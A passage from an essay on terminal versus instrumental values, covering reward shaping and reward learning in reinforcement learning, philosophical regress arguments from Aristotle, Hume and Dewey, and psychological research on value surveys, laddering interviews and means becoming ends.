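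However, there is a good case that the two agents have the same terminal values. When γ is 1, the agent with the added rewards gains a state's potential when it enters the state and loses the same amount when it leaves, so its total reward for any complete history is the original total minus a constant. Yudkowsky's model assigns utilities to complete outcomes, so by its standard the two agents have the same utility function, because adding a constant doesn't change the preferences a utility function represents. By contrast, nothing later cancels what the miser gets from his banknotes. The theorem is therefore a stronger argument against inferring terminal values from single rewards than against inferring them from choices.

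An agent with added rewards may still learn faster, but watching it learn does not always reveal whether it has them. Many learning programs keep a running estimate of how much reward each action will eventually bring. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora compared a program that receives the added rewards with one that does not receive them but starts with estimates based on the same potentials. He proved that the two make the same updates throughout learning and that, for a broad class of policies, their behaviour is indistinguishable.

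These results hold only under certain conditions. If every run stops at a time limit, the last potential does not vanish, and *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) shows that even adding a constant to all the potentials then changes the total. The classical guarantee also requires the potentials to stay fixed. Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that many current systems revise their guidance while the agent is still learning.

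### Better evidence, and how it can mislead

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) analyses how much an observer with unlimited evidence of various kinds could learn about an agent's reward function. An observer who sees everything a perfect agent would do in one environment still can't distinguish its reward function from any other with the same best actions. This doesn't matter if the observer only wants to act well in that environment, because any of those reward functions is enough to identify the best actions.

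The difference between rewards that fit the same behaviour can matter a great deal once the environment changes. Suppose a broken vending machine gives out tea or coffee at random, and a man thinks a cup from it is worth 50p. He may like both drinks equally, or he may love tea and find coffee worthless. If the machine starts giving out only coffee, a cup will still be worth 50p to him in the first case but nothing in the second, and his past behaviour at the machine doesn't show which is true. Skalse and colleagues proved that many kinds of evidence leave rewards almost completely undetermined wherever an action's likely results have changed. This strong result depends on letting the reward vary with where an action leads, as the man's enjoyment varies with the drink.

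Comparisons between examples of behaviour are much more informative. In a common method, people choose between short clips of behaviour, and a program looks for rewards that would explain their preferences. If people make more mistakes when two clips are nearly equally good, the pattern of mistakes shows how much better one clip is. Skalse and colleagues proved that enough comparisons of this kind would determine the reward for every step that is possible in the environment, and so would reveal whether someone had added shaping rewards.

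The proof assumes that people judge a clip only by the rewards in it. Marklund and colleagues think that people also consider where the clip leaves the agent. A clip that ends with the infection cured looks better than one that ends with the patient still infected, even if neither shows whether the patient lives. They proved that a program that learns from comparisons of single steps and doesn't allow for this will mistake a state's prospects for its reward. In the penicillin case, it would rate the cure 0.8 above a failed treatment and treat this difference as a terminal value.

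The paper uses a small example to show how much damage this can do. An agent waits a long time for a chance to pass through a costly stage, where it loses 1 per step, and reach a prize. Suppose the wait lasts 98 steps on average and the prize is 100. A full round takes about 100 steps and earns 99, or 0.99 per step. Now suppose a program mistakenly gives the costly stage a reward of 5 because it leads to the prize. Under the mistaken rewards, a full round earns only 1.05 per step, while staying in the costly stage forever earns 5 per step. The agent therefore stays there and really loses 1 at every step, the worst possible result.

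Potentials would not have caused this problem, because an agent gains nothing from them by staying where it is. Marklund and colleagues proved their result only for this simple environment. They expect the same problem wherever an agent can rarely reach the most rewarding states but can linger in a poor state that leads to them. They leave a general proof to future work.

### What if terminal values have no separate store?

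The model separates utilities from probabilities, but Yudkowsky admits that the human mind may not. The belief that we should ban guns doesn't feel different in kind from the belief that we should save lives, although most people who hold the first would defend it by its consequences. He also doubts that people remember how they acquired most of their values, and compares finding out to archaeology. Writers on the Alignment Forum go further and say that nobody knows whether humans have terminal values clearly distinct from their instrumental ones. People's values change over their lives and often contradict one another.

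The same writers say that the concept doesn't usefully apply to every AI system, and their example of a simple chess program shows how awkward it can be to apply. The program tries to have the most valuable pieces three turns ahead, which they call an instrumental value that serves an "implicit terminal value of winning". But such a program need not represent winning at all. If it could force a win in six moves by giving up its queen, it might well keep the queen. Its choices fit better with a terminal value for pieces, even though its programmer wanted it to win.

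*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) raises a broader problem for attributing goals to AI systems. Some researchers infer goals from behaviour and others look for them in internal states. Both approaches assume that one could list the system's goals, and a utility function with separate terms requires the same assumption. If there is no such list, there may be no fact about exactly which terms belong in the function.

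Even then, one can ask how a particular want would change if a belief changed. Suppose the man hears that the hospital can keep his sister alive without a cure. If his wish for the cure fades as much as the model predicts, from 0.8 to 0.1, it was instrumental. If it fades only to 0.3, some of it doesn't depend on what he now believes about her survival. He may partly want the cure for its own sake, because he hates the thought of her being ill, or he may not have fully absorbed the news yet. The question makes sense even if his mind has no separate place for terminal values, and the answer can be a matter of degree.

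## Must every chain of values end in a terminal value?

The shopper wants his keys so that he can drive, and he wants to drive so that he can get chocolate. Many philosophers have thought that such a chain must end in a terminal value. In *Concerning Moral Sentiment*, an appendix to his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*, Hume imagines asking a man why he exercises. The man wants to stay healthy because sickness is painful, but he can't give a reason for hating pain. Asked why he wants health, he might instead say that he needs it for his work, his work for money and money for pleasure. Hume thinks it would be absurd to ask why he wants pleasure.

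Aristotle made a similar argument in the *Nicomachean Ethics* some two thousand years earlier. Bridle-making serves riding, and a cavalryman's riding serves strategy, which aims at victory. If people chose everything for the sake of something else, he says, the process would go on forever and desire would be "empty and vain".

The two passages suggest the following argument:

1. Whatever a person values, he values for its own sake or for the sake of something else.
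2. If he values A for the sake of B, he values B as well.
3. A chain of values cannot go on for ever.
4. A chain of values cannot return to an earlier member.
5. So every chain leads to something he values for its own sake.

Hume defends premise 2 by pointing out that if we didn't care about an end, we wouldn't care about the means to it. Both philosophers assert premise 3. Neither states premise 4, but the argument needs it, because a circular chain might be finite and still never reach anything the person values for its own sake.

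Even if the argument works, it doesn't show that a chain stops when it reaches a terminal value. Aristotle says that people choose honour, pleasure, reason and virtue for their own sake, and would even if nothing came of them, but also for the sake of happiness. Vranas (2005), in *Aristotle on the Best Good*, borrows the example of a cellist whose playing is a terminal value in the middle of a chain, because she plays for the sake of playing and also to contribute to a string quartet.

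### Where people stop and where worth comes from

Hume's questions are about what a person cares about, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version about what is good. Someone might say that it is good to help people in need because it is good that their needs are met, and that this is good because it brings them pleasure. If each gets its goodness from the next, there must be something that is good without getting its goodness from anything else. The questions stop there because there is nothing left to explain.

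The psychological claim is that people's valuing stops somewhere, while the normative claim is that worth must have a source that does not get its own worth from elsewhere. A person's valuing can stop at something that is not such a source. The miser's stops at banknotes that are worth nothing. Similarly, a man might feed his children only so that they can earn money for him one day. His chain ends in money, but most people would say that feeding the children is good because of what it does for them.

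Interpreters disagree about which kind of claim Aristotle was making. On a common reading that goes back to Thomas Aquinas, he thought people could not desire or act without a final end. *The Argument for a Final End in Nicomachean Ethics 1. 1-2* (2026) instead reads the passage as advice that rational people do better to organise their lives around an end they want for its own sake. On this reading, a person can have "empty" desires, but he is reasoning badly if he does. Coren (2018), in *Making Sense of the Sentence*, thinks Aristotle's remark about empty desire looks false at first but becomes plausible as a claim about ordinary human lives and psychology.

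According to Richardson (1992), in *Degrees of Finality and the Highest Good in Aristotle*, Aristotle thought of the ultimate end mainly as a guide to action, and the view that it is the source of all other value belongs mainly to the Stoics and Neoplatonists. If Richardson is right, the normative claim needs a separate argument, because a goal can guide a whole life without being what makes everything in that life good.

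### From many ends to one

Readers have found three conclusions in Aristotle: that every chain ends somewhere, that all chains end in the same place, and that this place is happiness. The regress argument supports only the claim that every chain ends somewhere. To infer from it that all chains end in the same place is, as Reeve puts it in the notes to his translation, like inferring that there is one girl whom all boys love from the fact that each boy loves a girl. Writing E(x, y) for "chain x ends in y", the mistaken step goes from

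∀x ∃y E(x, y), "for every chain there is an end it reaches",

to

∃y ∀x E(x, y), "there is an end that every chain reaches".

A woman might practise the violin because she loves music and visit her uncle because she cares about him. These two chains end in different terminal values. In *Aristotle on the Good*, Williams (1962) translated Aristotle's argument into formal logic and found that its premises allow separate chains like these.

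Elizabeth Anscombe and Peter Geach accused Aristotle of making this mistake. Green points out in *Aristotle's Illicit Quantifier Shift* that critics disagree about where he made it. Some blame the opening of the book, which moves from the claim that every pursuit aims at some good to the claim that there is a good at which all things aim. Others blame the later sentence about infinity. It says, roughly, that if we want some end for its own sake and want everything else for the sake of that end, and if we do not choose everything for the sake of something else, then this end must be the chief good.

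Williams defends Aristotle by pointing to the word "if". Aristotle may be supposing that there is a common end without claiming to have proved it, and a few chapters later he still allows that there may be more than one. J. L. Ackrill objected that, on that reading, the remark about choosing everything for the sake of something else would serve no purpose.

According to Vranas, the remark helps to show that the common end is unique and serves nothing beyond itself, which is a good reason to call it the chief good. Suppose a person pursues everything else for the sake of happiness, and pursues at least one thing that is not for the sake of anything else. That thing can't be health or honour, because he pursues those for the sake of happiness, so it must be happiness itself.

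This clears Aristotle of the famous fallacy, but the common end remains an assumption. Reeve and Vranas find some support for it in what Aristotle says about crafts. Bridle-making serves riding, riding serves strategy, and strategy serves politics, which decides what citizens should study and how far. If every pursuit served politics in this way, and politics had a single end, every pursuit would share that end. The reasoning is valid, but it is hard to believe that every pursuit serves politics, since a government can regulate violin lessons without the violinist playing for the government's sake.

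Other defenders give Aristotle a weaker conclusion. *The Alleged Fallacy in Nicomachean Ethics I.2* reads him as claiming that each branching tree of pursuits has one highest good, though there can be several trees. Ralph McInerny, quoted in Feser (2011), denies that Aristotle wanted one end for all actions, since happiness consists of many kinds of virtuous activity. *Revisiting the Boy-and-Girl Fallacy at Nicomachean Ethics I 2* (2021) tries to remove the fallacy by following one manuscript's wording of the conclusion. McInerny's view is the most believable account of how people live, but it makes "the same place" mean much less, because the woman's music and her care for her uncle would share an end only as parts of living well.

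Aristotle argues that happiness is the chief good because people always choose it for itself and never for the sake of anything else. He admits that this sounds like a platitude. Nearly everyone agrees on the word, but some mean pleasure by it and others wealth or honour, and the same person may say health when ill and wealth when poor. The claim is fairly safe if "happiness" covers everything that makes a life go well, but then it tells us little. If happiness means pleasure, a mother who would die to save her son seems to be a counterexample.

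Williams suggests another reason Aristotle may have had for believing in a highest end. If pleasure and honour were both worth having for themselves and served no higher end, someone who had to choose between them would have no further reason to choose either. A higher end that both could serve would provide a reason. This explains why we might want a highest end, but it gives us no reason to think there is one. There is also another way to choose in decision theory, where a utility function can weight several terminal values without treating any of them as a means to the others. Aristotle, on Williams's reading, could still ask what justifies the weights.

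### Could a chain go on for ever?

Each generation of a family might look after an estate only so that the next generation can look after it too. If the family never dies out, this chain of values has no end. Aristotle would presumably call these desires empty, even though each generation gets what it wanted when its heirs take over. Tenen allows that someone could value things this way, but adds that it might be irrational.

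Perhaps the family really cares about the estate surviving through all the generations. In that case the family does have a terminal value, which is the whole series rather than its last member.

An endless chain causes more trouble for the normative claim, because nothing in it determines how much anything is worth. Suppose each generation's work is worth half as much as the next generation's. If the first generation's work is worth 1, the second's is worth 2, the eleventh's is worth 1,024, and the figures grow without limit. But the first could equally be worth 5, or nothing, with the other figures adjusted to match. And if there is any limit to how much a generation's work can be worth, however high, every generation's work must be worth 0.

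### Could a chain form a loop?

Tenen's example of a loop is a farmer who values himself partly for the sake of tending his fields, and values tending them partly for the sake of himself, because it gives him food or an income. Tenen is inclined to accept such loops as long as the farmer does not value anything directly as a means to itself. Someone who rejects loops can reply that the farmer values himself today for the sake of himself next year. These are different stages of his life, so the chain never returns to where it started.

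Williams rules out loops with two assumptions. The first is that if a person pursues A for the sake of B and B for the sake of C, he pursues A for the sake of C. The second is that if he pursues A for the sake of some other thing B, he does not pursue B for the sake of A. If he pursued A for B, B for C and C for A, the first assumption would imply that he pursues B for A. The second assumption rules this out, because he also pursues A for B.

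Real people do not always meet these conditions. Williams says they fit a fully rational and consistent person with settled desires, but that someone might well pursue A for B on one occasion and B for A on another. Tenen doubts the assumption that if A is for the sake of B, and B is for the sake of C, then A is for the sake of C. The farmer can want to tend his fields and want the fields to feed him without having any desire to contribute to himself.

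Vranas questions the assumption that two ends cannot each be pursued for the sake of the other. Williams treats something pursued for its own sake as a loop with a single member, and Vranas asks why anyone who accepts a loop of one should object to a loop of two. If a thing could create itself, why couldn't two things create each other? He recommends that opponents of loops instead describe such ends as pursued for the sake of no end, like things that nobody created. Tenen's account of valuing allows this, since a person can value a ring for its own sake without treating it as a means to itself.

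Opponents of loops still need a reason to reject them, and Vranas discusses one from Sarah Broadie and Christopher Rowe. They argue that a person in a loop could get everything he desires and still get nothing he really wants, because he wants none of it for its own sake. Vranas replies that this does not rule out a loop in which the person also wants one of the members for its own sake. Tenen's farmer is probably in such a loop, since he values himself only partly for the sake of his fields. If the rest of his concern for himself is for his own sake, his loop contains a terminal value and is not a counterexample to the regress argument's conclusion.

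### The loop in numbers

A small calculation shows what is odd about a loop with no terminal value in it. Let V(x) be the worth of the farmer's life and V(y) the worth of tending the fields. Suppose that his life is worth a times as much as the tending, and the tending b times as much as his life:

V(x) = a × V(y)

V(y) = b × V(x)

Putting the second equation into the first gives V(x) = ab × V(x). Unless ab is 1, V(x) must be 0, and so must V(y). If ab is 1, V(x) can be any number. With a = 2 and b = 0.5, for example, his life could be worth 10 and the tending 5, or 1,000 and 500, or both could be worth nothing.

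Now suppose his life also has a worth of 1 that does not come from the fields, and a and b are both 0.5. Then V(x) = 1 + 0.5 × V(y) and V(y) = 0.5 × V(x), so V(x) = 1 + 0.25 × V(x). His life is therefore worth 4/3 and the tending 2/3.

| a | b | Worth of x apart from the loop | V(x) | V(y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | Any amount | Half of V(x) |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 4/3 | 2/3 |
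| 1 | 1 | 1 | No solution | No solution |

The 4/3 is the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/16 + ..., where each trip around the loop adds a quarter of what the previous trip added. Adding these terms makes sense if each trip leads to a later stage of the farmer's life that is good in its own right. If it is the same life every time, 4/3 counts a single good more than once. In the last row, each trip adds as much as the one before, so the total grows without limit.

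A similar result holds for larger networks. Suppose several things get all their worth from one another, none has negative worth, and each is worth a weighted sum of the others, with weights that add up to less than 1. Then everything in the network must be worth 0, because otherwise the most valuable thing would have to be worth less than itself.

### Can values support each other?

The calculation is only an illustration. It assumes that worth comes in amounts, that it passes from one thing to another in fixed proportions, and that a thing's only worth is what it has in its own right plus what it receives from other things. Anyone who thinks that values support each other can deny that worth is passed along at all.

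A woman gardens with her friends. Gardening keeps her healthy, her health lets her garden, and the friendships make both more worthwhile. She might say that none of these would matter much alone, but that together they make a good life. On her view, their worth comes from how the three fit together, so it is a mistake to look for one that had worth first. The equations can't represent this because they have no term for the combination.

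But if her life as a whole is good, and doesn't owe its goodness to anything further, then it seems to have final value. Her garden contributes to it as a part, and each chain of values ends in the whole life. To avoid this, she would have to say that the whole is good because of the parts and the parts are good because of the whole. The dispute is then about whether explanations of worth can be circular. We can't settle that with the arithmetic, which is based on the assumption that worth is either there already or comes from somewhere else.

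### Dewey's roast pig

The American philosopher John Dewey denied that anything is simply an end. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, pragmatists like him think the world keeps changing, so the solution to one problem causes another, and an end in one context is a means in the next. On this view, a timeless list of things worth having for their own sake would be a mistake. McDonald explains that, for Dewey, people have to work out what is good in a situation from what is specifically wrong with it, evaluating ends as well as means.

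In *Theory of Valuation* (1939), Dewey used Charles Lamb's comic story about the discovery of roast pork. A house burns down with pigs inside, and people who touch the scorched pigs and lick their fingers find the taste delicious. From then on, they shut pigs in houses and burn the houses down. Dewey argued that if an end had the same worth whatever the means, this practice would not be absurd, because the people get the pork they wanted. It looks absurd only when we judge the pork together with the loss of the houses. He concluded that people cannot judge an end's worth separately from the means of reaching it.

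The best reply is that these people also care about having somewhere to live. They get a good dinner but lose their house, and the dinner can be worth having for its own sake without being worth a house. Losing a house matters only because people want to be warm, safe and dry, and one can ask why they want those things too. The regress argument therefore applies to what they lose as much as to the pork.

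Dewey is more convincing when he says that every end has further consequences. Someone who builds a house has reached a goal, but living in the house affects what he does next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that a thing can be good both for its own sake and for what it leads to, even if nothing is good only for its own sake. If so, a chain can contain terminal values, as the cellist's does, even if it never ends. Terminal values also don't have to be permanent. A boy may love football for its own sake at ten and not care about it at forty, whether or not reasoning changed his mind.

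Monroe Beardsley, who gave the example of the rare stamp, went further and argued that all value is extrinsic. He rejected the argument that the goodness of helping others must come from something that is good in its own right. Even if something were good in its own right, he thought, we could never know it, so it could play no part in our reasoning. The encyclopedia answers that something might still be good in this way. That is true, but the regress argument was meant to prove that something must be. Beardsley's doubt also threatens the psychological claim less, because the man with the sick sister can value her life for its own sake, and plan around it, even if nobody can know whether it has final value.

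## Do people's values form such chains, and can a means become an end?

Hume imagined asking a man again and again why he exercises. Psychologists have put such questions to real people, and have also asked many thousands to rank or rate what they value. Most of these surveys build on one that the American psychologist Milton Rokeach presented in *The Nature of Human Values* (1973).

### Rokeach's two lists

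Rokeach gave people a list of 18 "terminal" values, such as freedom, wisdom, true friendship and a world at peace, and a list of 18 "instrumental" ones, such as ambitious, honest, helpful and obedient. Schwartz (1994), in *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?*, explains that Rokeach took the values from earlier books, interviews in Michigan and words for personality traits, and dropped those that overlapped. According to WordDisk's *Rokeach Value Survey*, people rank the first list and then the second by importance "as guiding principles in YOUR life", so they don't have to compare values across the two lists.

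Rokeach defined a terminal value as a desirable state of life or of the world, and an instrumental value as a desirable way of behaving. Philosophers instead call a value instrumental when people hold it only for what it gets them. Rokeach listed honesty as instrumental because it is a way of behaving. But if a woman would tell the truth even when it would ruin her, she values honesty for its own sake, so it is one of her terminal values in the philosophers' sense.

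People can also value things on Rokeach's terminal list as means. Many people presumably want national security, for example, so that they and their families can live safely. A version of the form that the University of Colorado has put online also lists health, which people value both for its own sake and as a means. According to Schwartz, Rokeach accepted that people can treat any terminal value as a means to another.

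The survey therefore shows what people think is important but not why they think so. Someone might put family security first and wisdom second because she wants to be wise enough to look after her family, or because she cares about both, but more about her family. Psychologists often call such a ranking a "value hierarchy", as in Schwartz and Bardi (2001), *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, but it is an order of importance, not a chain of values.

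### Do the two lists behave differently?

Rokeach thought his lists also differed in content. The terminal values concern either the person or society, and the instrumental ones concern either morality or competence. If people think of the two kinds differently, they should rate them differently in some way. Early evidence fit this prediction. Schwartz and Bilsky (1990), in *Toward a Theory of the Universal Content and Structure of Values*, reported that terminal and instrumental values separated in every sample they studied.

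Between 1988 and 1993, Shalom Schwartz and his collaborators ran a much larger test, surveying 25,863 people in 44 countries, most of them schoolteachers and university students. Each person rated 56 values from −1 ("opposed to my values") to 7 ("of supreme importance"). The first 30 were phrased as nouns, like Rokeach's terminal values, and the other 26 as adjectives, like his instrumental ones.

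Schwartz mapped the values for each of the 97 samples, placing two values close together if people who rated one highly tended to rate the other highly as well. The nouns and adjectives did not fall in separate parts of the maps, as they should have if the distinction mattered. He thinks people in the earlier studies used the rating scale differently by the time they reached the second list, which made the values on each list look more alike than they were. In his new survey, people first picked and rated the most and least important values on each list, so that they would use the scale the same way for both lists.

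A smaller study supports him. Weishut asked 166 Israeli teachers to rate 89 values, of which 16 appeared twice, once as a noun and once as an adjective. The teachers gave both versions almost the same ratings. Schwartz decided the distinction was probably not worth keeping in surveys and replaced both of Rokeach's categories with the single word "goals".

*A functional approach to instrumental and terminal values*, by Allen, Hung Ng and Wilson (2002), provides some evidence on the other side. People who preferred instrumental values paid more attention to what products are useful for and judged them feature by feature. Those who preferred terminal values cared more about what products symbolise and judged them by overall feeling. Perhaps Rokeach's lists distinguish practical people from less practical ones, even if they don't divide values into two kinds.

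Schwartz's results are a good reason to give up Rokeach's distinction, but they don't count against the philosophers' one. Changing "honest" to "honesty" doesn't affect whether someone values honesty for its own sake. Schwartz didn't ask about that in his survey, so people may distinguish sharply between means and ends even if their ratings don't show it.

### Schwartz's circle

The maps instead reflected which values conflict with each other. Schwartz sorted values into ten types and predicted that they would form a circle, with compatible types next to each other and conflicting types on opposite sides. For example, people who pursue their own success often have less time for others who need their help, so achievement should be opposite benevolence. People who accept inherited customs tend to avoid novelty, so tradition should be opposite stimulation. Power and achievement should be neighbours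 because both involve being above other people.

The circle has two main contrasts. Schwartz found independence and novelty opposite tradition, conformity and security in 96 of the 97 samples, and power and achievement opposite concern for other people and for nature in 94. The exact order of the ten types was less consistent, and only ten samples matched his prediction perfectly. The match was better in Europe and other Western countries than in the Far East and South America. He notes that his survey covered only literate societies.

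Schwartz and Bardi found considerable agreement across countries about which values matter most. Macmillan's textbook table *Ten Cross-cultural Values, Ranked by Importance* lists benevolence first, followed by self-direction and universalism (concern for all people and for nature).

The circle of conflicts shows which values are hard to pursue together, but it doesn't show chains, in which people pursue one value for the sake of another. A man who cares about both power and achievement may want power so that he can achieve things, or achievements so that he can gain power, or both because he wants people to admire him. The circle would look the same in each case. To find out which is true, someone has to ask him why he wants them.

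### "Why is that important to you?"

Laddering is an interview method in which the interviewer keeps asking why. The Internet Encyclopaedia of Personal Construct Psychology traces it to the psychologist Hinkle, who studied the contrasts people use to make sense of the world, such as kind and unkind. He asked people which side of a contrast they would prefer to be described by and why, then kept asking why until they reached the values behind their answers.

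Market researchers took up the method to find out why people buy things. Reynolds and Gutman (1988), in *Laddering Theory, Method, Analysis, and Interpretation*, give the standard instructions. The interviewer first finds a difference that matters to someone, such as the size of a bottle, asks why it is important, and then asks the same question about the answer. Reynolds and Gutman expect people to start with attributes of the product, go on to the consequences of using it and finish with personal values. This follows Gutman's 1982 "means-end theory", which holds that people choose products whose attributes lead to consequences that serve their values.

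One of their examples comes from a woman who took part in a study of salty snacks:

| Her answer | Reynolds and Gutman's label |
|---|---|
| Flavoured chip | Attribute |
| Strong taste | Attribute |
| Eat less | Consequence |
| Don't get fat | Consequence |
| Better figure | Consequence |
| Self-esteem | Value |

A woman prefers flavoured chips because of their strong taste. She eats fewer of them as a result, so she doesn't get fat, has a better figure and thinks better of herself. If she found out that strong flavours made her eat more, her wish to keep her figure and think well of herself would give her a reason to buy plain chips.

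Some steps in the ladder don't lead from a cause to its effect. A strong taste is one of a flavoured chip's own qualities, not something the chip causes in the way that driving to the supermarket gets someone there. Not getting fat and having a better figure may also be the same thing. So although the ladder has six items, it may have fewer than five steps from a means to an end.

The ladder also doesn't show that self-esteem is a terminal value. Reynolds and Gutman class self-esteem as a value, so the ladder is complete once the respondent mentions it. She might want self-esteem for its own sake, or because it gives her confidence at work.

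### Do the interviews find chains or produce them?

In another of Reynolds and Gutman's interviews, a man says he likes a wine cooler, a bottled drink made with wine, when he gets home from work. Asked why a satisfying drink is important to him, he answers that he just enjoys it. Hume would have stopped asking there, but Reynolds and Gutman use the interview to show how to help someone who can't think of a further reason.

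The interviewer asks what the man would drink if he had no wine cooler. He says he would probably have a light beer, but once he starts on beer he finds it hard to stop. Then he falls asleep early and misses the chance to talk to his wife after the children have gone to bed. The ladder now ends with good family life, and his enjoyment no longer appears in it.

The man may well care about both. But his first answer was perfectly good, and an interviewer who always asks for a further reason tends to miss the things people value for their own sake at the start or in the middle of a chain. The cellist who plays both for the love of it and for her quartet might end up with a chain in which playing is only a means.

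Reynolds and Gutman recommend other ways of getting past an unhelpful answer. The interviewer can stay silent until the person thinks of a reason. In one example, a person who likes a drink's bubbles at first sees no benefit in them and has no particular reason for liking them, but thinks of one during the silence, and the ladder eventually reaches the satisfaction of finishing a chore. Interviewers can also ask what other people's reasons might be, or reveal something personal about themselves, "typically fabricated", to make the person less inhibited. About a quarter of people still can't produce more than one ladder.

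This doesn't prove that the reasons are false. On Tenen's account, a person can value his refrigerator's wiring without having thought about it, so a reason that someone gives only when questioned may have been his all along. The best evidence would be what the man does when the facts change. If beer stopped making him sleepy and he went back to drinking it, talking to his wife was probably one of his reasons for choosing wine coolers. If he stayed with wine coolers, he may have been right when he said he just enjoys them.

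Researchers can also introduce chains when they combine the interviews. Reynolds and Gutman count how often people link one thing to another and draw the most common links on a single map. If several people link A to B, others B to C, and others C to D, the map shows a chain from A to D. Reynolds and Gutman point out that this can happen even if no one person gave the whole chain.

### Means that work in both directions

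The marketing scholars Johan van Rekom and Berend Wierenga noticed that laddering can hardly produce a loop. The interviewer keeps asking for a further reason, so someone who has said that A is important because of B doesn't get the chance to add that B is important because of A. A few loops turned up anyway. Among people who wanted to lose weight, for example, some said that looking better would raise their self-esteem, and almost as many said that self-esteem would make them look better.

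Van Rekom and Wierenga (2002), in *Means-End Relations*, therefore asked about both directions. They first held laddering interviews with 20 Dutch students about choosing an employer, and picked the 11 goals that the students most often mentioned as ends, such as feeling fine, personal development and getting far in their careers. They then sent 1,000 students a questionnaire with 110 questions, which covered every pair of goals in each direction. Of these students, 136 answered every question.

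Van Rekom and Wierenga found that, on average, agreeing that A leads to B multiplied a student's odds of agreeing that B leads to A by about 3.3. If these goals formed a hierarchy, students who agreed with one direction should usually have denied the other. The estimate allows for how often each student named each goal as a means and as an end, which matters because a student who says yes to almost everything will agree with both directions of most pairs by chance. But of the 126 students for whom they could calculate a figure, only 70 tended to see the links as working both ways, while 45 tended to see them as working in one direction and 11 showed no tendency.

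They repeated the study at a Dutch software company, where 146 employees answered questions about what motivated them at work. Each employee got one of three versions of the questionnaire, each covering eight goals. Employees in all three groups also tended to see the links between goals as working in both directions.

The students had also rated how important each goal was. A goal's height on the map from the laddering interviews was almost uncorrelated with its importance (−0.09). For example, "get far in your career" was fairly high on the map, but the students did not think it especially important. The number of links a goal had to other goals correlated much more strongly with its importance (0.74), though both figures are based on only ten or so goals.

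Van Rekom and Wierenga concluded that people's goals are better described as a network than as a hierarchy. In the published version, *On the hierarchical nature of means-end relationships in laddering data* (2007), they said more cautiously that the relations are "not necessarily hierarchical". Reynolds, who had helped to develop laddering, reviewed this research with Joan Phillips in *A hard look at hard laddering* (2009). They argue that results are clearer when researchers keep to the method's basic assumptions, and they call for more work to validate the method.

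The questionnaires don't show that people value things in a circle. A student can believe, probably correctly, that motivation leads to good work and that good work leads to motivation, without wanting each only for the sake of the other. He may want both because he enjoys his work, or he may want motivation this year for the sake of good work next year. He may also agree with both statements just because the two ideas seem closely related.

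People can give chains of reasons when asked, but any single chain is probably one route through a larger network. The interviewer's question partly determines the route and makes every link look as if it runs only one way.

### Goal systems

Arie Kruglanski and colleagues (2002), in *A Theory of Goal Systems*, propose that people's goals and means form a network rather than a chain. They are linked in memory, so thinking of a goal can bring to mind the ways of reaching it. The links can be strong or weak, and a goal can have several means, while the same means can serve several goals.

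Several means can serve one end, which Kruglanski calls "equifinality". Someone who wants to get fit can swim, run or cycle, and can go running if the pool closes. One means can also serve several ends, which Kruglanski calls "multifinality". A woman may cycle to work to stay healthy, save the bus fare and avoid the traffic. These are three chains that start with the same bicycle ride, and in a laddering interview, an interviewer who followed only one would miss two of her reasons.

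A means that serves several ends gives people more for the same effort, but it can also seem less suited to each end. Zhang, Fishbach and Kruglanski (2007) call this "dilution". In one of their experiments, people tried a pen that doubled as a laser pointer. Those who had used both functions were less likely to choose that pen when they only needed to write, although it still wrote just as well. In the formal model of choice, the pen's instrumental value for writing would not fall, because a second use doesn't make it less likely to produce a written page.

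Kruglanski and colleagues later applied the theory to activities that people do for their own sake. In *A Structural Model of Intrinsic Motivation* (2018), they propose that such an activity has "fused" with its end, so that the person no longer experiences the two as separate. They expect fusion to be more likely when the activity serves only one goal and when the reward comes immediately. Someone who started running to relieve stress, and who feels calmer with every stride, may come to experience running and being calm as the same thing.

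This could be how a means becomes an end, but the runner may still be running to feel calm, without noticing that purpose because the calm comes so quickly. If running stopped calming her and she gave it up without regret, it had been a means all along, however closely she associated it with calm.

### Mill's miser and Allport's sailor

In the fourth chapter of *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill gives the classic argument that means can become ends. He says that money was originally no more desirable than a heap of shiny pebbles, because it is worth only what it can buy. People wanted it for the things they could get with it, but came to associate it with them so strongly that many now want it for itself. Their wish to own it can be stronger than their wish to spend it, and can keep growing as they lose interest in what it would buy. Mill thinks the same happens with power and fame.

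Mill thinks the love of virtue arises in the same way as the love of money. A child might tell the truth at first because his parents praise him for it and punish him for lying, and grow into a man who would be ashamed to lie even if nobody could find out. Mill considers this a much better result, because the love of virtue makes a person a blessing to others, while the love of money often makes him harmful to them.

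A sceptic can usually find some other purpose. The miser may fear poverty, enjoy knowing that he could buy a castle, or want his neighbours to envy him. The honest man may want to avoid feeling guilty. These explanations can be hard to rule out from behaviour alone, though fear of poverty could not explain why the man with the tin kept his banknotes once he knew they were worthless.

Mill's belief that people desire only happiness as an end creates a further difficulty, because it commits him to saying that a man who desires money for itself desires it as part of his happiness. If the man wants money because having it makes him happy, money looks like a means again. If having money makes him happy only because he already wants it, happiness doesn't explain the desire.

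The American psychologist Gordon Allport made a similar claim in 1937 without tying it to happiness. He was arguing against theories that traced every adult motive back to instincts or childhood needs. He held that a motive can outlive the need it grew from and become "functionally autonomous". His best-known example is a former sailor who may have first gone to sea to earn a living, but still longs for it now that he is a rich banker.

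The sailor may have loved the sea from his first voyage and also needed the wages, in which case the sea was always an end for him as well as a means. Or he may miss his youth or the company of a crew, and the sea reminds him of that. To show that a means had become an end, Allport would have needed to know what the sailor cared about at the start as well as what he cares about now.

The other common explanation is habit. David McClelland, for example, argued in 1942 that functional autonomy was a case of extinction, the gradual fading of learned behaviour after its rewards stop. On that view, an autonomous motive is a learned response that has not faded yet.

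Habit explains some of these cases much better than others. A man who has just moved house might drive to his old address after work out of habit, but he doesn't want to be there and turns round as soon as he notices. The banker knows he no longer needs a sailor's wages, yet he still longs for the sea. Allport later distinguished the autonomy of routines and addictions that merely keep going from the autonomy of interests and values that have become part of a person's idea of himself. Only the second kind is a good candidate for a means that has become a terminal value.

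### Working for points

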